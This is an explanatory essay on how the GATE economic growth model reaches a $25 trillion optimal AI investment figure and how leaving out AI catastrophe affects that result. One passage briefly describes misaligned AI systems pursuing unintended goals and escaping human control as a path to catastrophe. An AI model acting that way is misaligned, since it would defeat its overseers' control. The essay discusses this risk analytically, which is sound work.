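# Investment and acceleration advice from AI growth models that leave out catastrophe

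## What AI growth models calculate, and what it means to leave out catastrophe

Economists study how artificial intelligence affects the economy with growth models, sets of equations that link investment, technology and labour to output over time. Some of these models also calculate optimal investment, the amount that would leave people best off over the long run, given what the model includes and leaves out. The best-known figure comes from GATE, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reported that GATE simulations put optimal AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion. That is almost a quarter of gross world product (GWP), the total output of the world economy, which is about $110 trillion a year at the start of the simulation. It is also 50 times the $500 billion committed to Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project.

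Some AI researchers warn that advanced AI could permanently escape human control. GATE includes no such event, so in the model no amount or speed of investment in AI can lead to catastrophe. How strongly the $25 trillion figure supports investing more depends on how this omission affects the calculation.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies the development of AI, released the GATE model in March 2025. Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues (2025) set out its equations in *GATE*. The model is the main case here because its results are in dollars and because Epoch AI, in its impact report for 2025, calls it the most complete macroeconomic model of AI automation that it knows of.

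### How automation raises output

In a standard growth model, output depends on labour, on capital such as machines and buildings, and on how productively people combine the two. Adding only one input brings diminishing returns. With GATE's default weight on capital of 0.35, doubling the capital stock raises output by about 27 per cent, while doubling both capital and labour doubles output. Because investment can double the number of machines but not the number of workers, and GATE's default population grows by only 0.25 per cent a year, scarce labour limits growth over the long run.

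AI loosens this limit. Once software can do a task that people used to do, money spent on chips buys more "digital workers" for that task. Erdil and colleagues describe this as turning labour into something a society can accumulate, as it accumulates factories. Higher output then pays for more chips, and the additional digital workers raise output again. The economist Ben Golub, in a review that Epoch AI published, disliked the wording because society would be accumulating algorithms and specialised hardware rather than actual workers, but he accepted the modelling as a reasonable starting point.

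Tasks that machines cannot yet do limit growth. In an example from Epoch AI's documentation for GATE, AI supplies unlimited labour for one third of all tasks, while people put the same effort as before into the other two thirds. If the tasks depend fairly strongly on one another, total output rises to 2.25 times its former level and stops there, because the remaining human tasks limit it. Economists call this the Baumol effect. If machines could do every task, this limit would disappear. Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Economics of p(doom)* that output could then grow nearly as fast as the stock of computing hardware, which they put at 20 to 30 per cent a year based on historical rates. Their model generates growth in much the same way as GATE but includes human extinction, so modelling fast growth does not require leaving catastrophe out.

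### How a planner turns the future into one number

These equations show what follows from a given amount of investment. To find the best amount, the modeller adds a social planner, an imagined decision-maker who divides the whole world's output each year between consumption and various kinds of investment. The planner acts for a representative household, a single average household that stands in for everybody. Erdil and colleagues chose this set-up partly to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how AI firms compete. Golub notes a further justification from textbook economics, which is that sufficiently complete markets would reach the planner's solution by themselves if the side effects of research are ignored.

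The planner needs a way to compare high consumption now with high consumption later. It starts with utility, a measure of how much good a given level of consumption does the household. Utility rises with consumption, but each further dollar adds less than the one before. The parameter η, which economists call relative risk aversion, sets how quickly the extra value falls. At GATE's default of 1.45, a household that has doubled its consumption gains about 37 per cent as much from an additional dollar as it would have before. At η = 2, it gains 25 per cent as much.

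To illustrate these values, suppose the household is offered a coin toss that will either double its consumption or reduce it. Epoch AI explains that with η at 2, the household is indifferent to the bet when the possible loss is a third of its consumption. With η at 1.45, it would accept a possible loss of about 41 per cent. The name "risk aversion" can be misleading here, though, because GATE's default simulations contain no chance events. In them, η only determines how willing the household is to consume less today so that it can consume more later.

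GATE also discounts future utility. Its documentation sets the rate at 5 per cent a year, so utility a year from now counts for 95 per cent of the same utility today, and after about fourteen years it counts for half. The planner multiplies each year's utility by its discount weight and adds up the results over an indefinite future to get the household's lifetime utility. Optimal investment is whatever makes that total as large as possible.

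If a household expects to consume three times as much in ten years as it does now, an extra dollar then will do it about 20 per cent of the good that a dollar does today. Ten years of discounting reduce this to 12 per cent, so a dollar invested now must return about $8.20 in ten years to be worth the sacrifice. If the household expected its consumption to stay the same, $1.67 would be enough. Rapid growth thus raises the return an investment must earn, and AI investment in GATE earns it because the gains from automating the world's labour are so large.

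This is the only test an investment has to pass. More consumption always raises utility, and no investment endangers later years, so the planner's only reason to invest less is that investing reduces consumption today.

### Three things a model can leave out

Catastrophe means human extinction, or a comparably large and lasting loss, caused by AI. Growiec and Prettner use the related term existential risk, which also covers futures in which people survive but can never again develop a civilisation.

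AI could bring about such a loss in several ways. A misaligned AI system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, defines catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control and attributes it to misalignment, arguing that a more capable system is both more likely to pursue unintended goals and better able to escape control. An accident can happen even if a system has exactly the aims its makers wanted. The system may fail at a critical moment, or people may lose control of something dangerous that it helped them build. People may also misuse AI to cause harm deliberately. Growiec and Prettner include only AI takeover in their calculations and add that accidents and misuse would increase the total risk.

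A model that "leaves out catastrophe" may omit the bad outcome itself, the effect of the planner's choices on its probability, or the option of spending money on safety. These omissions affect the model's answer in different ways.

In GATE, for example, nothing the planner does can lead to an AI failure that ends consumption or permanently reduces it. The model includes one environmental danger, the heat that very large amounts of computing would release, but only as an upper limit on how much computing the world can do in a year. This limit can slow the economy, but it never harms the household in any other way.

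Suppose a modeller adds a 1 per cent chance of extinction every year, regardless of how much anyone invests. The model now includes catastrophe, but the planner can do nothing to prevent it. A constant danger works like a higher discount rate, since consumption in a later year is worth something only if people are alive to enjoy it. In the example above, the return a dollar must earn over ten years rises from $8.20 to about $9.10. The planner cuts every long-lived investment a little, railways as much as data centres, and has no particular reason to be careful with AI, because restraint would not reduce the risk. A reader told only that "the model includes extinction risk" could easily miss this.

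The speed of AI progress can also affect one part of the danger and not another. Gan measures danger by the hazard rate, the probability of catastrophe in a given period if it has not happened yet, and divides it into two parts. "State hazard" comes from operating a system of a given capability and accumulates month by month. "Step hazard" comes from advancing to a more capable system whose properties nobody yet knows. Step hazard depends on how far AI advances and is the same at any speed. If a given advance carries a cumulative hazard of 0.12, it brings an 11 per cent chance of catastrophe whether it takes one year or three. A planner who faced only step hazard might have good reason to stop short of a certain capability, but would gain no safety by approaching it slowly. Under state hazard, a slow approach adds to the danger unless people use the time to make the systems safer, because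 the world spends more months with each system along the way.

**Safety spending.** A model may include catastrophe and make it depend on AI development, yet give the planner no way to reduce the danger except to develop less AI. In Gan's model, a laboratory divides its computing power between customers, research that makes AI more capable, and safety research, and the knowledge gained from safety research lowers the hazard of every later system. Growiec and Prettner likewise ask how much a planner would pay to reduce the risk. A planner who could remove a 10 per cent risk of extinction for 1 per cent of output would normally pay rather than forgo the growth. Without that option, the model overstates the conflict between growth and survival, which biases it towards caution. Leaving out catastrophe, or its dependence on AI development, has the opposite effect because it removes the planner's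 reason to be cautious about AI.

GATE lacks all three. Adding only the first would change its results slightly and for reasons that have little to do with AI.

### Why ordinary omissions are different

GATE leaves out much besides catastrophe, as its builders acknowledge. Potlogea and Ho mention future regulation, the slow spread of new technology through the economy, market power, and the robots that physical tasks would require. Erdil and colleagues add the supply of training data and the time that displaced workers need to retrain. Including these factors would mostly reduce or delay projected growth. Other omissions lower projected growth. For example, the model holds productivity outside AI constant, which excludes the general scientific progress that AI might speed up.

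All of these affect how much growth a given investment will produce. When Potlogea and Ho switched on two optional settings, one for investors' doubts about how much work AI can automate and one for research benefits that developers fail to capture, initial AI investment fell from 24 per cent of GWP to about 15 per cent. The planner still welcomes whatever growth AI can deliver, provided that it does not reduce current consumption too much. But if catastrophe is included, a path with higher growth could be worse than a path with lower growth, even if the investment were free.

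Erdil and colleagues suggest that users of GATE might cap large training runs to imitate regulation of advanced AI. In the model's standard planner problem, such a cap can only lower the household's lifetime utility or leave it unchanged, because the planner has already chosen the best available path and the cap removes options without preventing any harm. Better data on robotics or retraining would change the estimated loss but could not turn it into a gain. If the model made the probability of catastrophe depend on the size of training runs, the same cap might reduce that risk enough to outweigh the loss.

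A representative household is an average, and an average can rise while many people lose their livelihoods. A model that tracked separate groups might therefore count some growth as harmful even without a catastrophe. Taxes and transfers could in principle share the gains of a richer world, but no such remedy exists after extinction.

Externalities are harms and benefits that fall on people other than those who make a decision. AI research produces both. Golub lists knowledge that spreads to other firms among the benefits, and political instability and the loss of control of weapons and biohazards among the harms. Developers don't fully account for either the benefits or the harms. GATE has an optional setting for the benefits, the R&D wedge, which lowers research investment because developers do not capture everything their research is worth to society. It has no equivalent setting for the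 harms. A social planner, unlike a firm, weighs every externality in the equations, but GATE's equations include no harm from loss of control, so even a perfectly benevolent planner would choose the same $25 trillion.

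## How GATE arrives at $25 trillion

Each year the planner in GATE divides the world's output among consumption, ordinary capital, AI chips, research into better chips and research into better algorithms. The last three count as AI investment. They increase the computing power available to AI, which lets it automate more tasks, and the additional output gives the planner more to divide the next year. The $25 trillion is the AI investment in the first year of the path that gives the household the highest lifetime utility.

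### From money to computing power

GATE measures computing power as effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by a factor for better algorithms. The unit is the effective FLOP. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and it counts as two effective FLOP once better algorithms can get the same result from half as many operations.

At the start of 2025, a dollar of AI hardware could perform about 10^18 FLOP a year, an estimate that Epoch AI derived from the price and speed of Nvidia's H100 chip. Research raises this figure. If H is the computation that a dollar of hardware can do in a year, then

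growth rate of H = θ × H^(−φ) × R^λ

R is yearly spending on chip research. The constant θ matches the starting growth rate to today's observed rate, φ sets how much harder further progress becomes as chips improve, and λ sets how strongly extra spending speeds up progress. Progress in algorithms follows an equation of the same form. Epoch AI sets λ at 0.14 for both chips and algorithms, so a tenfold increase in research spending speeds up progress by only about 38 per cent.

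By default, chips initially improve by 27.5 per cent a year and algorithms by 70 per cent. Progress slows as each approaches a ceiling of 100,000 times the 2025 level for chips and 10,000 times for algorithms. At both ceilings, a dollar of hardware would deliver a billion times as much effective compute as in 2025. Epoch AI calls the ceiling for algorithms highly speculative and considers anything from a hundredfold to a trillionfold improvement possible. Better algorithms immediately make every existing chip more useful, whereas better chip designs help only when somebody buys new chips. About 30 per cent of the chip stock wears out each year.

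Buying chips quickly is expensive. New chip factories take around two years to build, and the supply chain depends on specialised machines and materials, so Epoch AI added a steep adjustment cost. Let x be the chips added in a year as a share of the existing stock. With the default settings, each dollar's worth of chips then costs

((1 + 2x)^4 − 1) / 8x dollars

Each dollar's worth of chips costs about $2.30 when replacing the 30 per cent that wear out, $10 when adding as many chips as already exist, and $100 when adding three times as many. Much of any sudden rise in spending therefore goes into higher costs, and the $25 trillion in large part reflects the planner's willingness to pay them.

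### From computing power to automated tasks

The planner uses some effective compute to train AI systems and the rest to run them. Training determines which tasks AI can do. The largest training run at the start of the simulation takes 5 × 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for Google's Gemini Ultra. Training a system that can do every economically useful task takes 10^36.5 effective FLOP, about 60 billion times as much. Epoch AI took this figure from a 2020 report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who compared AI training with the human brain and with evolution. It treats anything from 10^33 to 10^41 as plausible.

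Developers can make up for some missing training by letting a system compute for longer on each task. In GATE, using 100,000 times as much computation to run a system has the same effect as using about 300 times as much to train it. The largest training run in 2025 is therefore equivalent to roughly 1.6 × 10^28 effective FLOP if the planner uses this option fully.

AI can already do about 10 per cent of tasks when the simulation begins. This share stays fixed until training compute, including the boost from running AI for longer, reaches about 10^30.5 effective FLOP. From there, each tenfold increase adds roughly 15 percentage points until AI can do every task. Training compute thus has to grow about 200-fold before AI takes over any new tasks, and the planner spends heavily during this period to reach the automation that follows.

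The number of "digital workers" in the economy depends on how much computing power it takes to run each one. Matching one human worker for a year takes 10^15 effective FLOP on the easiest task and 10^24 on the hardest. The computing power available for running AI at the start, about 10^28 FLOP a year, could supply ten trillion digital workers for the easiest task, compared with a worldwide human workforce of 3.6 billion. It could supply only ten thousand for the hardest task, even if a system existed that could do it.

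### From tasks to output

Digital and human workers enter an equation for the world's output, Y:

Y = A × T^(1−α−μ) × K^α × F^μ

T is effective labour, the combined work of people and AI. K is ordinary capital, such as machines and buildings, and F is anything that investment cannot increase, such as land. A, which stays constant, is the productivity of the economy outside AI. The exponents set how strongly each input affects output. Epoch AI's defaults are 0.35 for α and zero for μ, so F drops out and output becomes A × T^0.65 × K^0.35.

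Effective labour combines the work done on all tasks, numbered by i from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest:

T = (∫ T_i^ρ di)^(1/ρ), with i running from 0 to 1

T_i is the number of people working on task i, plus the number of digital workers on it if AI can do the task. The parameter ρ sets how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. Any negative value produces the Baumol effect, and a more negative value makes it stronger. The default, −0.65, comes from studies of how easily whole economies substitute one input for another.

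This equation puts a ceiling on effective labour for any share of tasks automated by AI. The table gives the ceiling as a multiple of the human workforce, assuming unlimited digital workers for every automated task. In GATE's default setting, people whose tasks are automated move immediately to the remaining tasks. An optional setting keeps all workers on their current tasks.

| Share of tasks automated | Ceiling if workers move | Ceiling if workers stay |
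|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 5.8 | 2.9 |
| 70% | 21 | 6.4 |
| 90% | 345 | 35 |

The ceiling on output is already high when AI does half the work. Even at 30 per cent of the work, unlimited digital workers could raise output about 80 per cent above that of an economy without AI, with no additional capital. This helps explain why Potlogea and Ho's simulations showed annual growth above 20 per cent with only 30 per cent of tasks automated, a result that surprised them. Annual growth above 30 per cent, which economists who study AI often call "explosive", required automating 50 to 70 per cent of tasks.

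### What the planner maximises

The planner compares all possible paths of spending by the household's lifetime utility:

U = ∫ e^(−(β−g)t) × (c(t)^(1−η) − 1) / (1−η) dt, with t running from zero to infinity

Here t is time in years and c(t) is consumption per person. The discount rate, β, is 5 per cent a year. Population growth, g, is 0.25 per cent a year and is included because there will be more people to consume later. The first factor therefore reduces the weight of each successive year by about 4.75 per cent. The second factor converts consumption into utility, with η set to 1.45.

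With today's consumption set to 1, utility today is zero. It rises to 0.60 when consumption doubles and to 1.43 when consumption grows tenfold, but it can never exceed 2.22. Extreme wealth in the distant future therefore adds little, and the planner gains most by making the household considerably richer soon.

Epoch AI took GATE's 5 per cent discount rate from a range of rates that governments use to discount future consumption. Such rates usually already allow for people becoming richer, but GATE applies the rate to utility, where η allows for this again. A lower rate would make the planner more patient and probably raise optimal investment above $25 trillion.

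Consumption plus investment cannot exceed output in any year. Within this limit, the planner also decides how to split effective compute between training and running AI, and which tasks people should do. The problem is too complicated to solve with algebra, so a computer starts with one path of decisions and keeps adjusting it to raise lifetime utility. Epoch AI warns that this search can go wrong for some parameter values. It also expects the results to depend most on the training requirement, the returns to research, and the point at which new automation begins.

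### The published results

In its March 2025 announcement of *GATE*, Epoch AI reported that investment in the world's supply of computing power might exceed 10 per cent of GWP, about 50 times the level at the time. Under its default settings, the model immediately allocated 20 per cent of GWP, or nearly $20 trillion a year, to AI development as a whole. The announcement listed this allocation among the model's unrealistic predictions. In June 2025, Potlogea and Ho gave a higher figure, $25 trillion or 24 per cent of GWP, but did not explain the difference.

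The world saves about 27 per cent of its output, or $30 trillion a year, and normally invests it in houses, roads, factories and other capital. AI investment of $25 trillion would take up five sixths of those savings. In the simulations, much of the money comes from ordinary capital, because the planner stops building other things in order to build data centres and chip factories. The rest has to come from consumption.

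Growth then runs at two to twenty times its recent average of about 3 per cent a year over the roughly ten years that automation takes. With default settings, it already reaches 23 per cent in 2027, a figure Potlogea and Ho consider "extremely unlikely" to prove correct.

### Why a single year is worth trillions

Potlogea and Ho explain the size of the investment mainly by the world's wage bill. Workers earn around $50 trillion a year, and AI would capture much of this under full automation, so even a huge investment could pay for itself by bringing full automation forward. They cite Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (Sevilla et al., 2024), which put labour pay at about $60 trillion and argued that capturing even a fraction of it would justify investing trillions. In GATE's production function, labour receives 65 per cent of output, or about $72 trillion.

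On this view, if AI could do all of the world's paid work nine years from now instead of ten, its owners would collect one additional year of pay, or $50 trillion. Discounted over ten years at 5 per cent, that is worth about $30 trillion today.

This describes an investor's motive better than a planner's. If AI merely took over existing work, its owners would receive money that now goes to workers, but the household, which represents everybody, would consume no more than before. The planner gains only from additional output. Epoch AI also argued from additional output, pointing out that standard economic models predict growth at least ten times as fast once AI replaces most or all human labour, and that reaching this point earlier could be worth a substantial portion of world output.

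GATE's utility function can turn that claim into a number. Let consumption stay level until full automation and grow by 20 per cent a year afterwards, and ignore population growth. Counted from the moment of full automation, the faster growth adds

(1 / 0.45) × (1 / 0.05 − 1 / 0.14) ≈ 28.6

units of discounted utility. The 0.45 is η minus 1, and the 0.14 is the discount rate plus 0.45 times the growth rate. One unit is what a year's consumption would be worth if every dollar of it were as valuable as the household's last dollar today.

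Discounting reduces the 28.6 units to 17.3 if full automation comes in ten years and to 18.2 if it comes in nine, so having it a year sooner is worth about 0.89 units (calculated from unrounded figures). A household that gives up a share x of this year's consumption loses ((1−x)^(−0.45) − 1) / 0.45 units, which reaches 0.89 when x is about 53 per cent. The household would therefore give up more than half of this year's consumption to have full automation a year sooner. With world consumption at about $80 trillion, that is $42 trillion.

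The result is fairly robust to the assumptions. If growth after automation were only 5 per cent a year, the household would still give up about a third of a year's consumption, or $26 trillion. It would give up about the same if growth were 20 per cent but η were 2. The calculation shows why the planner will pay ten or even a hundred times the normal price for chips, but not how much sooner a given investment brings automation, which in GATE depends on the equations for chips, research and automation.

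### What the optional settings change

Both of the optional settings that reduce investment are off by default. One of them, the R&D wedge, divides research spending by a chosen number before it enters the research equations, so research appears less productive to the planner than it is. The planner doesn't revise its plan when research turns out better than expected. When Potlogea and Ho switched on the wedge, AI investment in 2025 barely changed. GATE's equations suggest this is because the wedge has a limited effect on progress and leaves the planner's incentive to buy chips largely intact. With λ at 0.14, dividing research spending by ten, as they did in their combined simulations, reduces the rate of progress by only 28 per cent.

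This makes the setting a weak test of whether companies invest so much less than the planner because they cannot capture the benefits. A firm that buys chips also has to worry that competitors will drive down the price of AI services, and the wedge does not reduce the firm's income from those services.

The other setting, which has a larger effect, introduces uncertainty about how much AI can automate. The planner considers several possible limits to automation and weights the household's utility under each by its probability. Potlogea and Ho had the planner assign a 50 per cent chance that AI would never get beyond 30 per cent of tasks and a 50 per cent chance that it could eventually do all of them. Together with the R&D wedge, this belief lowers investment to about 15 per cent of GWP, or roughly $16.5 trillion. The planner invests less because chips bought for full automation would be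 worth much less if automation stopped at 30 per cent.

The planner is initially unsure whether automation will stop at 30 per cent, but in these simulations AI always goes on to automate everything. Once automation passes 30 per cent, the planner knows this will happen, and investment speeds up again. If automation did stop at 30 per cent, growth in later years would be much lower, but the planner's first decision would be the same because it depends on what the planner believes when making it.

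Potlogea and Ho also ran the model with both settings on and with workers unable to change tasks. Growth still reached 12 per cent a year when AI had automated 40 per cent of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their twentieth-century peak, and it became explosive around full automation. They added no further obstacles, partly because they worried about forcing the model to produce a result they had already chosen.

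### The gap between the model and actual spending

Epoch AI started its simulations from spending of about $200 billion on computing power, based on what the major AI firms spent in 2024. Spending has grown quickly since then. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to invest $725 billion in 2026, 77 per cent more than the $410 billion of the previous year (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, 2026). Amazon has since raised its plan to $220 billion (Fortune, *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*, July 2026), and Google's parent company, Alphabet, has raised its plan to $195–205 billion (SiliconANGLE, *Alphabet's stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again*, July 2026).

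The $725 billion only roughly matches AI investment in GATE, because it includes data centres and equipment for other purposes and leaves out all other companies and most research salaries. It is about 0.7 per cent of the GWP that GATE starts with. The planner's $25 trillion for 2025 is 34 times as much as the $725 billion, and the more cautious $16.5 trillion is 23 times as much. Even if the four companies' spending kept growing by 77 per cent a year, it would take about six years to reach $25 trillion.

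Potlogea and Ho say they do not entirely understand why the gap is so large. Besides the obstacles represented in the model's optional settings, they suggest that investors may expect governments to tax unusually high profits from AI, or may be reluctant to bet when nobody can calculate the odds. People also tend to assume that the future will resemble the past, and to do what others do. Or investors may see something about AI that the model gets wrong. Potlogea and Ho still take the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, to be weighed against the harm that AI development may do to others.

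Part of the gap probably comes from how GATE treats physical bottlenecks. In the model, more money always buys more chips immediately, though at a rapidly rising price. Epoch AI's 2024 study of scaling found firmer limits. It estimated that training runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be feasible by 2030, with electricity the first constraint and chip manufacturing the next. New power stations would take three to five years to arrange, and the chips for such a run would cost around $200 billion. Spending $25 trillion on AI in 2025 could not have bought anything close to the computing power that the same money would buy in later years.

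GATE's adjustment cost captures some of this, but *GATE* acknowledges that shortages of energy and manufacturing capacity could slow the growth of computing power in ways its cost equation misses. The first-year figure is especially sensitive to this problem because the simulation starts from the economy at the beginning of 2025 and lets the planner rearrange all spending at once, whereas real companies would need years to build up to the same level. Epoch AI expects the model's early investments to differ greatly from actual investments, and treats its numbers as much less reliable than the general patterns.

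### What the planner never has to consider

The version of *GATE* that Epoch AI released in March 2025 lists many limitations of its model, which omits training data and retraining, among other things. The model's single measure of effective compute cannot distinguish an algorithm that achieves existing abilities with less compute from one that creates new abilities. According to the paper, delays in moving data between chips could severely limit training runs beyond about 10^28 to 10^31 FLOP. The model's list of tasks is fixed, so no new kinds of human work appear, and it does not separate physical tasks from mental ones. It also leaves out regulations that reserve certain work, such as a judge's, for people.

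The section does not mention loss of control, misuse or extinction.

The uncertainty setting doesn't introduce any danger either. The worst outcome it allows is that automation stops early and leaves the planner with too many chips. In the scenario that Potlogea and Ho used, AI would still do 30 per cent of the world's tasks, enough to more than double effective labour if there were plenty of digital workers. The planner might regret investing so much, but the household would keep everything AI had already added to its consumption.

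GATE's utility integral has no term for the probability that the household will still be alive, and its human workforce grows by 0.25 per cent every year regardless of what the planner builds.

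## Whether a model's optimum is a forecast or a recommendation

Readers can take the $25 trillion figure as a forecast of what investors will do, a claim about what would happen under certain conditions, the solution to a mathematical problem, or a recommendation for what the world should do. Leaving out catastrophe seriously weakens some of these claims but hardly affects others.

### Four readings of $25 trillion

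A forecast states what somebody expects to happen, and events can prove it wrong. As a forecast for 2025, $25 trillion would have been far too high. It is about 60 times the $410 billion that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon together invested that year, and adding every other company would not come close to closing the gap. Catastrophe matters to a forecast of investment only if fear of it changes what investors or governments do, because an investor who ignores the danger builds the same data centres whether or not it is real.

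A conditional forecast is a prediction of what would happen if certain assumptions held. For example, an engineer can calculate how far a valley would flood if a dam broke, even if she doesn't expect it to break. The $25 trillion figure depends on GATE's equations for chips, research and automation, and on the assumption that a single planner controls the output of the entire world. No such planner exists, so actual spending in 2025 could not show whether the conditional forecast was right.

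GATE's growth rates come closer to a usable conditional forecast, because computing power would raise output in much the same way no matter who paid for it. But the published rates still depend on the planner's decisions. The model's 23 per cent growth for 2027 follows two years of investment on a scale that nobody is attempting.

The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin discussed this problem in their podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* (2025). Benzell would let GATE's users set the share of output that the world saves. He thinks the planner's utility function does little except determine this share, in an unrealistic and confusing way. If users chose the saving rate, GATE would show how much growth follows from a given rate, but it would no longer identify the best one. Benzell had suggested this to GATE co-author Tamay Besiroglu about a year before the episode.

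Any conditional forecast from GATE also assumes that no catastrophe happens. If the chance of one by 2035 were 10 per cent, the model's growth path could describe only the other 90 per cent of cases. Readers who remember this can still learn from the path, but they can't use it alone to judge how good the future looks on balance.

An optimum is the answer to a mathematical problem. If the computer has searched properly, $25 trillion is the correct solution to GATE's equations, whatever the facts about the world. Two people can agree on this figure even if one puts the risk of extinction from AI at 10 per cent and the other puts it at zero.

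To treat the optimum as a recommendation about what somebody should do, a reader has to believe that the equations are close enough to the truth, that discounted household consumption is the right thing to maximise, that nothing left out would change the answer, and that somebody can act on it. Leaving out catastrophe casts doubt on the third of these. It is also unclear who could act on the figure, because no government or company controls a quarter of the world's output. For the United States alone, $25 trillion would be most of a year's GDP.

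A more modest recommendation would be that the world should invest more in AI than it does. This can be right even if the model has large errors. If GATE overstated the optimum tenfold, the right amount for 2025 would have been $2.5 trillion, still about six times what the four companies spent. But the recommendation is wrong if the model omits a harm that grows with AI investment, and each additional dollar adds more harm than gain.

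### What Epoch AI claims for the number

Epoch AI's documentation for the interactive version of GATE calls the model's outputs conditional forecasts and says they are not Epoch AI's own forecasts of AI or the economy. It advises users who get a strange result to change the settings slightly. If the result then changes a great deal, that would suggest that the search for an optimum has failed.

When it announced *GATE*, Epoch AI described the results as a qualitative picture of dynamics that "we are likely to see play out in AI". This is still a forecast, because it implies that Epoch AI expects heavy investment before automation and faster growth after it, even though it does not endorse any particular figure.

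The two readings are hard to keep apart in practice. Potlogea and Ho describe the $25 trillion as optimal investment and later discuss the difference between GATE's "investment predictions" and what companies actually spend. They also ask why people aren't investing $25 trillion, a question that makes sense only if a well-functioning market should come close to the planner's choice. Some of the ambiguity comes from economists' habit of calling any model output a prediction, whether or not they expect to observe it.

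The *GATE* paper also invites readers to use the model for policy. It is meant to help policymakers think through possible paths of AI development, and it suggests simulating subsidies for AI research or hardware taxes that would slow the growth of computing power. It also says that varying the planner's preferences can show whether society invests "too little" and so delays breakthroughs. Judging that society invests too little is close to recommending that it invest more.

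Potlogea and Ho come closer still in their June 2025 post, where they argue that if the result is even roughly right, current AI investment is too conservative, contrary to the common view that it is a bubble. They treat the result as some evidence of underinvestment, to be weighed against AI's negative externalities, but do not estimate how large those are.

GATE's result is strong evidence that the world invests too little in AI only if the model would be unlikely to show a large shortfall when investment is already sufficient. Suppose a reader starts out 50 per cent confident that investment is too low, and GATE would show a large shortfall in 95 per cent of cases where it is too low and 80 per cent of cases where it is not. The result should then raise the reader's confidence to only 54 per cent. If the 80 per cent figure were 20 per cent instead, confidence should rise to 83 per cent.

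Benzell and Fradkin struggled to get a different answer from GATE. When Benzell entered the most pessimistic values the interactive version accepts, the world economy still grew by 10 per cent in 2030. He thought that even a model whose authors expect rapid growth should allow for the possibility that it doesn't happen. Leaving out catastrophe adds to the problem, because GATE's results would show the same shortfall even if the danger made current investment too high.

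Potlogea and Ho can reply that they did not design the model to reach this result. They started from a standard growth model, set its parameters from evidence and expert opinion, and still found rapid growth after adding several of the sceptics' objections. They also point out that GATE attracts criticism from both sides, since some AI researchers find it far too conservative. This is a reasonable defence of the growth results, but it gives less support to the claim that the world invests too little, because the objections they added concerned obstacles to growth rather than its dangers.

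Benzell and Fradkin judged GATE separately as a prediction and as a tool for thinking about scenarios. Each put the chance that world growth would exceed 20 per cent in 2027 at about one in a thousand, and reading the paper barely changed their estimates. Fradkin nevertheless valued the model for making technologists' assumptions clear enough for economists to dispute. To make it useful for planning, Benzell wanted explicit controls for government policy, including regulation and safety checks that speed AI up or slow it down. With such controls, any advice drawn from the model would be advice that policymakers could act on.

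### When a planner's choice predicts a market

The question of why nobody invests $25 trillion relies on the first welfare theorem, a standard result in economics. Under certain conditions, companies and households that pursue their own interests together make choices that no planner could improve on for everybody. In a model with one representative household, those choices are the ones the planner would make.

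Under GATE's default preferences, a household that expects to consume three times as much in ten years wants about $8.20 back then for every dollar it gives up now, a return of about 23 per cent a year. In a market, it would lend to companies only at that rate. The return on data centres would fall as companies built more of them, so companies would keep borrowing to build until the next one earned just 23 per cent. The planner would stop at the same point, because it compares the same return with the same sacrifice.

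For the planner's solution to match the market's, markets must be complete, meaning that people can trade every future good and insure against every outcome. Firms must also lack the power to set prices, and every benefit or harm to other people must have a price. In his review for Epoch AI, Ben Golub recommended that the GATE paper point out this link between planner and market. He thought the two solutions might coincide exactly in some version of the model if intellectual property rights rewarded researchers well enough.

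Golub observes that GATE's developers do not present its planner as a stand-in for the market, because they do not envisage working markets for AI research. The paper on *GATE* lists the planner among the model's limitations. Investment coordinated for everyone's benefit may be a poor guide to how quickly competing laboratories develop AI, and the model cannot show when a dominant firm would delay or rush the release of a new system. The model also produces no wages or interest rates, so nobody can yet compare an interest rate from GATE with the rates that investors actually accept. The developers would like to add wages and interest rates in a market version, partly because such prices reflect what people expect and would let researchers test the model early.

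The authors describe GATE's optional uncertainty setting as a model of what *investors* believe about automation, although the planner makes all the decisions. They also expect the setting to give more realistic projections. A reader could easily conclude that GATE with this setting on predicts what financial markets will do.

Real markets could invest either more or less than the planner. Fradkin guesses that they invest less, because the inventors of a widely useful technology capture only a small share of its benefits. Benzell stresses that laboratories in a race duplicate each other's work. He would divide GATE's training figures by five to allow for five leading laboratories, although he accepts that this might delay progress by only a year. Golub adds that where one firm can win most of the market, companies may invest too much early on to secure later monopoly profits. A gap between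 the planner's figure and actual spending therefore does not show by itself which market failure caused it.

For a market to account fully for the risk of catastrophe, developers would have to pay everyone whose life their systems endangered, and nobody could collect compensation after extinction. Without such payments, private investors have little reason to consider most of the danger they create, and GATE leaves out all of it. The omission therefore matters less if GATE's $25 trillion is read as a prediction of what an unregulated market would invest than if it is read as a recommendation. The prediction is still far off, but for other reasons.

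### Other models without catastrophe

Many growth models that leave out catastrophe don't calculate an optimal level of investment in AI. Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) was a forerunner of GATE that also linked computing power to the automation of tasks. Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) describes Davidson's work as an analysis of what could make economic growth take off as technology approaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can perform every task humans can.

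Davidson's model takes the growth of AI spending as an input set by the user, so it projects the effects of that spending and does not recommend an amount. His central estimate was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do a fifth of cognitive work to being able to do all of it. The equations contain no catastrophe, but Davidson was interested in the speed of this transition largely because of AI risk. Although the projection might excite an investor, it served as a warning that a short transition would leave people less time to prepare for dangerous systems.

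Korinek and Suh also let AI advance at a fixed rate that nobody in the model chooses. Households decide how much to save, but their savings do not affect how soon AI can do a given task. In the business-as-usual scenario, some tasks always remain for people and wages keep rising. Two other scenarios reach full automation, one in twenty years and one in five, and growth in both is about ten times as fast as under business as usual. A fourth has an early burst of automation followed by slower progress on the remaining tasks. None of the four scenarios includes catastrophe, though Korinek and Suh mention existential risk in their review of earlier research.

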